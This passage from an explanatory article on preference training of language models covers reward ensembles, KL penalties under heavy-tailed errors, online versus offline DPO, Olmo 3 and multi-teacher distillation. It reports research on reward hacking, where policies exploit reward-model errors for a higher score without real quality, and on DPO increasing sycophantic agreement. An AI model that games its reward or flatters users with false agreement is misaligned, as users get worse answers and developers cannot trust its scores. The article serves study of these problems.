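Collecting fresh labels during training is the remedy with the best support. If a developer splits training over a distance d into k rounds and fits a new reward model before each one, the formula from Gao and colleagues gives an additional gain of βd log k, where β is again the fitted constant. At the distance where the gain from a single round would peak, four rounds would yield 2.4 times as much. This calculation assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that distances simply add up, and the researchers did not test it. Anthropic's weekly updates are evidence that fresh labels help, since workers preferred the policy whose training comparisons included answers from newer models. However, new labels from the same raters would not remove a bias that those raters share.

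An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models instead of one. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes three ways to combine the scores. Suppose three models score the bad answer D at 9, 0 and 0, and all score C at 2. Taking the mean puts D ahead, 3 to 2. Taking the lowest score puts C ahead, 2 to 0. The third way subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean. With a weight of 0.1, this also puts C ahead, 2 to 1.2.

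All three fail if the models make the same mistake, and models trained on the same raters' choices are likely to share a bias towards long or agreeable answers. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in a 2023 paper that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Ensembles also need more memory and computation, as *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) notes in arguing for a less demanding way to estimate uncertainty.

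Correcting for length solves only part of the problem. Rafailov and colleagues added a length term to DPO for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. This raised the length-adjusted win rate, but the rise and fall remained and may have become worse. The corrected version also did worse than ordinary DPO when the model was close to the reference model.

A similar correction exists for sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing it. In the example above, that penalty is 0.5. They have not tried it in training, though they cite an earlier experiment in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-n. The developer needs a reliable detector of agreement with false beliefs, and a policy trained against the detector may learn to exploit its mistakes too.

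### When a KL penalty cannot help

The KL penalty relies on the assumption that a model must diverge far from the reference model to reach an extreme score. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this assumption fails when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a huge error shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

Suppose the reference model gives an answer with a score above x with probability 1/x², and that such scores are pure error. Scores above a million then have a probability of one in a trillion. A policy that gives answers with scores this high once in 100,000 times, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by at least 10. Its KL divergence from the reference model is only about 0.00015 nats. The policy gets a much higher average score with almost no penalty, but is no more useful than the reference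 model. If the probability fell as e^(−x) instead, the same gain would require a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, however, Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the penalty raises true quality without limit, provided that quality itself has no upper limit. Real errors are probably not independent of quality, as length bias and sycophancy show, so this guarantee may not hold in practice.

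Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model would score too highly. Using the best of these 1% of the time would have added 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by about 0.02. Heavy tails therefore don't explain the declines that others have measured, but rewards from other sources could have them. A developer can rule out this failure by capping the reward.

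## Comparing the methods and combining them in practice

The methods differ in the data and memory they need and in when they use most of their computation. The table includes online DPO, in which the policy generates new answers during training and a reward model or other judge turns them into preference pairs. Offline DPO uses a fixed set of pairs.

| Method | Data | Models in memory | Main use of computation | Changing the target later |
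|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Prompts and a reward model | Policy, value model, reward model, reference model | Writing answers during training | Train again |
| GRPO, RLOO | Prompts and a reward model or checker | Policy, reward model, reference model | Writing several answers per prompt during training | Train again |
| Offline DPO | Preference pairs | Policy, reference model | Updating the policy on fixed pairs | Relabel the pairs and train again |
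| Online DPO | Prompts and a reward model, checker or other judge | Policy, reference model, judge | Writing and scoring answers during training | Train again |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | Prompts and a reward model or checker | One at a time | Writing answers between rounds of training | Train again |
| Best-of-n | A reward model | Unchanged language model, reward model | Writing extra answers for every request | Swap the reward model at any time |

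A developer who has only preference pairs can still use any of these methods, by first fitting a reward model to the pairs.

### DPO against PPO in 2024

The original DPO experiments favoured DPO, but two studies from 2024 favoured PPO. Xu and colleagues found in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that a carefully tuned PPO beat DPO on every task they tried, from dialogue to competitive programming. Ivison and colleagues found in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* that PPO had a smaller advantage, of up to 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general tasks. Better preference data improved some results by up to 8%, so the data mattered more than the algorithm.

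These comparisons don't show why PPO did better, because PPO differs from offline DPO in three ways: it learns from on-policy answers, uses a separate reward model, and has a different loss. Later studies varied these features separately.

### How fresh the answers need to be

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, used the DPO loss for both online and offline training, so the loss could not explain any difference between them. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts and used GPT-4o as the judge. For online training, they fitted a reward model to the same human comparisons, starting from the same SFT model. The policy then generated 25 summaries of each post, and the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest formed a new preference pair.

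Online DPO beat offline DPO by 10 to 12 points in win rate. A second pass of offline DPO did not close the gap. A round of online DPO also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, and used no new human judgements.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied how often the model that writes the answers receives new parameters. In the offline runs, the starting model wrote all the answers. In the online runs, the writing model received new parameters after every update, and in the semi-online runs, less often. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on mathematics problems, using an automatic checker to label the answers, and separately on user requests, using a reward model. For each task, they used the same checker or reward model in all the runs.

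| Training | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 27.3% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, new parameters every 10 updates | 57.2% | 81.6% | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 83.1% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% | 54.3 |

The first column shows accuracy on mathematics problems, and the other two show scores from language models that judge chat answers. Semi-online DPO gave most of the benefit on two of the three tests. It is also easier to run, because the GPUs can generate the answers for the next ten updates in parallel. Waiting 100 updates made chat training unstable.

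The chat results may overstate the gains. Answers grew longer during online training because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores. Lanchantin and colleagues used a length-adjusted reward to choose which version of each model to test, and AlpacaEval 2 also corrects for length, but neither correction is perfect.

### Separating the three causes

The choice of loss seems to matter least. Online DPO and GRPO scored within a point of each other on MATH-500, and each did better on one of the chat tests. But in the mathematics experiments of Xiong and colleagues, repeated rounds of DPO did worse than both PPO and GRPO.

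Fresh answers clearly matter when the scorer is good. Lanchantin and colleagues used the same loss and scorer for offline and online DPO, so the gap of 5 points on MATH-500 and 12 on Arena-Hard must come from the answers. The checker or reward model could provide new information about each fresh answer.

Zhang and colleagues measured the reward model's separate contribution by adding one to offline DPO without generating new answers. Their method, DP3O, fits a reward model to the original pairs and uses it to estimate the probability that the chosen answer wins. The policy then learns to predict a weighted average of this estimate and the original label. If the estimate is 70% and the two have equal weight, the policy learns to predict 85% instead of 100%.

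The researchers tested DP3O on Pythia-2.8B, using a larger reward model as the gold standard. The table shows the result alongside those from their three-round DPO experiments. Each figure is the average of the win rates against the SFT model and against the chosen answers in the dataset.

| Answers used for training | No separate reward model | Separate reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 63.3% | 68.0% |
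| Fresh answers in three rounds | 66.8% | 72.7% |

In the bottom left cell, DPO's implicit reward labelled the fresh answers. Fresh answers and a separate reward model each added about 4 to 6 points, and together they added 9.4. The softer labels alone do not explain DP3O's gain, since ordinary label smoothing lowered the win rate to 54.7%. The comparison is imperfect because DP3O uses the reward model's probabilities, while the iterative method uses only its choice of the best and worst answers. DP3O also gained less on larger models. On AlpacaEval 2, its length-controlled win rate with Llama-3-8B was 19.3%, compared with 18.2% for DPO.

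With a bad reward model, training on fresh answers can work less well than training offline. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels, three rounds of iterative DPO still beat offline DPO, by 54.4% to 49.1%. With 45% flipped, offline DPO fell to 37.6% and iterative DPO to 11.3%, well below the untrained model's level, because each round trained the policy on more of the reward model's mistakes. Few real datasets are this noisy, but a developer who has little confidence in the labels has a reason to use offline DPO.

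### The coverage argument

The result of Swamy and colleagues is puzzling because their reward model had learned only from the original pairs, so labelling more answers with it cannot add information about what people prefer. Song and colleagues had offered an explanation in 2024, based on how well the pairs cover the answers a policy might give.

Raheja and Pochhi define coverage through the ratio π(y|x)/μ(y|x), where π is the policy and μ is the distribution that produced the answers in the dataset. They average this ratio over the policy's own answers, and a large average means that the policy favours answers that are rare in the data.

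Suppose the toy dataset consists of samples from the reference model. For the optimal policy π* with β = 1, the average is 0.179²/0.5 + 0.292²/0.3 + 0.529²/0.2, which is about 1.75. For a policy that always gives C, it is 5. If the reference model also gives the worthless answer D once in 1,000 samples, the average for a policy that always gives D is 1,000, while the average for π* is still about 1.75.

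In the theorem described earlier, Song and colleagues proved that offline methods such as DPO need a bound on this average for every policy, while online reinforcement learning needs one only for the optimal policy. On real prompts, most answers have tiny probabilities, so the bound that offline methods need is extremely large.

Online methods need less because they apply the KL penalty to the policy's own answers, and an offline method can add the same penalty without new labels. Song and colleagues' hybrid method, HyPO, trains on fixed pairs with the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty measured on fresh answers. According to Swamy and colleagues, such a penalty narrows the gap with fully online methods but doesn't fully close it. They also note that SimPO does well on several benchmarks without a reference model, and that their own online and offline runs used the same regulariser.

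Coverage explains bad offline runs better than it explains the differences between good ones. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, χPO helped a great deal at bad settings but hardly at all at DPO's standard settings.

### Whether judging is easier to learn than writing

Swamy and colleagues propose a different explanation. They prove that RLHF and direct training reach the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express the same reward functions and training finds the exact optimum. The advantage of online training must therefore come from a difference in how easily a real network learns a reward model and a policy from limited data.

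They argue that recognising a good answer is often simpler than producing one. Judging a route through a maze only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while producing one requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. In the toy example where A begins with "No" and B and C with "Yes", a reward model only has to score three finished answers. The optimal policy must choose "Yes" as its first word with probability 0.82, which depends on the rewards of every possible continuation.

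If networks need fewer examples to learn simple functions, a reward model will learn a simple rule that fits the comparisons. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy to do well under that rule. Offline DPO has to learn the policy directly from the comparisons, among many more possibilities. Researchers call the difference in difficulty between learning the rule and learning the policy a generation–verification gap.

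Several results support this account:

- Reward models much smaller than the policy selected summaries about as well in best-of-n as reward models of the policy's size, and larger ones did not help. Judging these summaries therefore seems to take less capacity than writing them.
- A separate reward model predicted held-out human choices better than a model that scored answers by adding up token log-probabilities. DPO's implicit reward did worst.
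- Almost tripling the number of prompts for online training barely changed the win rate, so the benefit did not come simply from having more samples.
- When the task was to write a two-word summary, which should be about as hard to write as to judge, online training added at most about one percentage point.

The last result also fits the coverage argument, because a dataset can cover two-word answers much more easily than long ones. Swamy and colleagues also tested full-length summaries, using word overlap with a particular human summary as the reward. Scoring a summary this way requires knowing the human summary, and anyone who knows it can copy it. Online training gave no improvement. But a learned reward model would probably be poor at predicting overlap with a text it has not seen, and a poor reward model would make online training useless under any theory.

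In Razin and colleagues' experiment with Hamiltonian cycles, DPO's implicit reward learned to recognise valid routes, but the model never learned to write them. This is evidence against part of the argument. The theory also predicts that the gap between online and offline training will disappear with enough data. The gap stayed at 10 to 12 points for every dataset size that Swamy and colleagues tried, which they attribute to having far fewer comparisons than the task needs.

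### Where offline DPO holds up

If Swamy and colleagues are right, online training should have its largest advantage on long tasks that require planning. Answering difficult questions by searching the web is one such task, and in *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to do it without any online reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 33,000 example runs, then had it make several attempts at each question. A language model scored the attempts, and pairing the two best with the two worst gave about 21,000 preference pairs for DPO.

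The table compares the result with WebExplorer-8B, an agent of the same size trained with online reinforcement learning.

| Test | OffSeeker after SFT | OffSeeker after DPO | WebExplorer-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| BrowseComp | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| HLE | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

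Each agent scored higher than the other on three tests. Most of OffSeeker's ability came from imitation, and DPO added 1 to 4 points. The two agents had different training data, so the table does not isolate the effect of training online. That effect varies between agents. On BrowseComp-ZH, reinforcement learning raised the score of the 30-billion-parameter WebSailor-V2 from 28.3 to 44.1, while DeepDive-9B's score fell from 15.7 to 15.1.

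Cost is the stronger argument for training offline here. When Zhou and colleagues tried GRPO, 50 updates cost about $350 in search fees, and each update took 20 to 30 minutes. Collecting the offline examples also required web searches, but a developer can reuse those examples in any number of training runs.

### Combining preferences with checkable tasks

Most developers want a model that is both correct and pleasant to use, and training for one can harm the other. When Lanchantin and colleagues used online DPO to train a model only on chat, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. They then tried three ways of combining rewards for the two goals.

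| Training | MATH-500 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 58.7% | 34.9 |
| Chat only | 35.0% | 50.4 |
| Both together | 57.3% | 57.1 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7% | 62.3 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3% | 61.2 |

Adding training on mathematics improved the chat scores, perhaps because some of the chat test's prompts are about mathematics and code. Training on chat last removed all the gains in mathematics, so the order of the stages matters.

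### The Olmo 3 recipe

The Allen Institute for AI trained *Olmo 3* with SFT, then offline DPO, then reinforcement learning with a modified GRPO, and published the data and results for every stage. It measured each stage's contribution on a 7-billion-parameter model that reasons before answering.

| Stages | Average score on ten tests |
|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 |
| SFT and DPO | 72.7 |
| SFT and reinforcement learning | 71.9 |
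| SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning | 74.1 |

DPO added 2.6 points on its own and 2.2 when reinforcement learning followed. These figures come from single runs, and most of the tests measure reasoning and knowledge rather than what users like.

The developers made the DPO pairs for this model without human comparisons, using a shortcut called delta learning, in which a strong model writes the chosen answer and a weak one writes the rejected answer. They used Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, and assumed that the larger model's answer was better. Training a development version of Olmo to imitate the chosen answers alone lowered its average score from 70.3 to 64.5, because Olmo had already learned from better examples. DPO on the pairs instead raised the score to 72.9, because the model could still learn how to improve from the difference between the answers.

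Olmo 3 also has a version that answers without reasoning first. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) breaks down this version's preference data into 125,000 pairs from the same shortcut, 125,000 pairs judged by GPT-4.1 and 10,000 synthetic multi-turn conversations. The GPT-4.1 pairs did not help at first because nearly all the candidate answers were good. The developers then included answers from weak models among the candidates and used the worst answer as the rejected one.

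Human preferences therefore affect this recipe mostly indirectly, through the earlier training of Qwen and GPT-4.1. People contributed more directly by writing many of the prompts in real conversations with chatbots. The developers also read sample answers when choosing between versions of the model. They preferred a more concise version that scored lower on some tests, and they limited the difference in length between chosen and rejected chat answers to 100 tokens.

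AI-generated preference pairs can pass on faults as well as skills. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO and stayed high after reinforcement learning. Training only on the delta-learning pairs led to more sycophancy than training only on the pairs GPT-4.1 had judged. When pairs are labelled by model size, training reinforces every difference between the large model and the small one, including unwanted ones.

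In the reinforcement learning stage, programs checked the answers to mathematics, coding and precise instruction-following prompts, while Qwen3 32B scored the chat answers. Chat made up about a fifth of the prompts for the reasoning model and 29% for the direct one. The developers dropped the KL penalty and found that this did not cause over-optimisation. Training on precise instructions alone lowered chat scores, but mixing in other tasks prevented this.

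The last stage, reinforcement learning, still reversed some of DPO's gains in chat. The direct 32-billion-parameter model's AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 42.2 to 69.7 with DPO, then fell to 59.8 with reinforcement learning. Over the same stages, its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 12.7 to 35.2 and then to 67.8. A developer who cares most about chat might therefore stop earlier or give chat more weight in the final stage.

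### Distillation from specialist teachers

In 2026, several developers split this last stage into separate runs and then combined the results. Lambert traces the method, multi-teacher on-policy distillation, to Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash. It has four steps:

1. Train a specialist model, called a teacher, for each domain, such as mathematics, coding or following instructions.
2. Have a single student model write an answer to a prompt.
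3. Ask the teacher for that domain how probable it finds each token of the answer.
4. Update the student to reduce KL(student ‖ teacher).

Suppose the student starts as the toy reference model and the teacher has reached π* for β = 1. The student's signal for each answer is the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's, which is −1.03 for A, −0.03 for B and 0.97 for C. These are DPO's implicit rewards for π*. Because the RLHF objective equals a constant minus β times the divergence from π*, a student that imitates this teacher also maximises the RLHF objective. Preferences can therefore shape the final model without a reward model in the last stage.

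*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training each specialist with SFT and then GRPO, using reward models suited to its domain's criteria for success. Human judgements can enter here through the reward models for tasks that a program cannot check. The later distillation uses more than ten teachers, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026). The distillation compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, not just the token the student generated.

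Other developers removed rewards from the final stage. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a student model trained only to minimise its divergence from twelve teachers. *Motif 3* (2026) describes training with seven teachers, with the automatic checkers switched off and no KL penalty towards a reference model. MiMo-V2-Flash's method, by contrast, can mix the teachers' signals with rewards for correct results.

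Distillation avoids having to score a proof and a well-written letter on the same reward scale, because every teacher's signal is a log-probability. In their distillation, Solar Open 2 and Motif 3 send each prompt to one teacher, so a teacher trained on people's chat preferences directly affects only chat prompts. The mathematics teacher sets the tone of mathematics answers, though chat preferences may still influence it through the student's shared parameters.

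The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) says that the student matched or exceeded the strongest teacher in most domains of mathematics and coding tests. But the student may not need to write its own answers, as it does in on-policy distillation. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a finding that well-tuned distillation on fixed answers works as well, and that merging the teachers' parameters recovers most of the gains. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a way to calculate a combined model directly, layer by layer, from specialists that share a base model. The combined model came close to each of two teachers and had a higher average accuracy than either. Distillation by training is still necessary when the teachers differ from the student in size or design.

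### What closed laboratories do not publish

Much less is known about the leading closed models. Lambert says in his lecture that the latest GPT models also use multi-teacher distillation, but gives no details. He also reproduces an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training and reinforcement learning grew from 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while pre-training fell from 67% to 7%. The later figures are projections, and the estimate doesn't distinguish between learning from preferences and learning on checkable tasks.

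OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish how many human comparisons they collect for their current models, what share of the labels comes from AI, or how they weight preferences against other rewards. They occasionally disclose some details, as when OpenAI said that the April 2025 update to GPT-4o used thumbs up and thumbs down as a reward. These disclosures do not let outsiders measure what human preferences contribute to a closed model, in the way they can for each stage of Olmo, an open model, using the data its developers publish.
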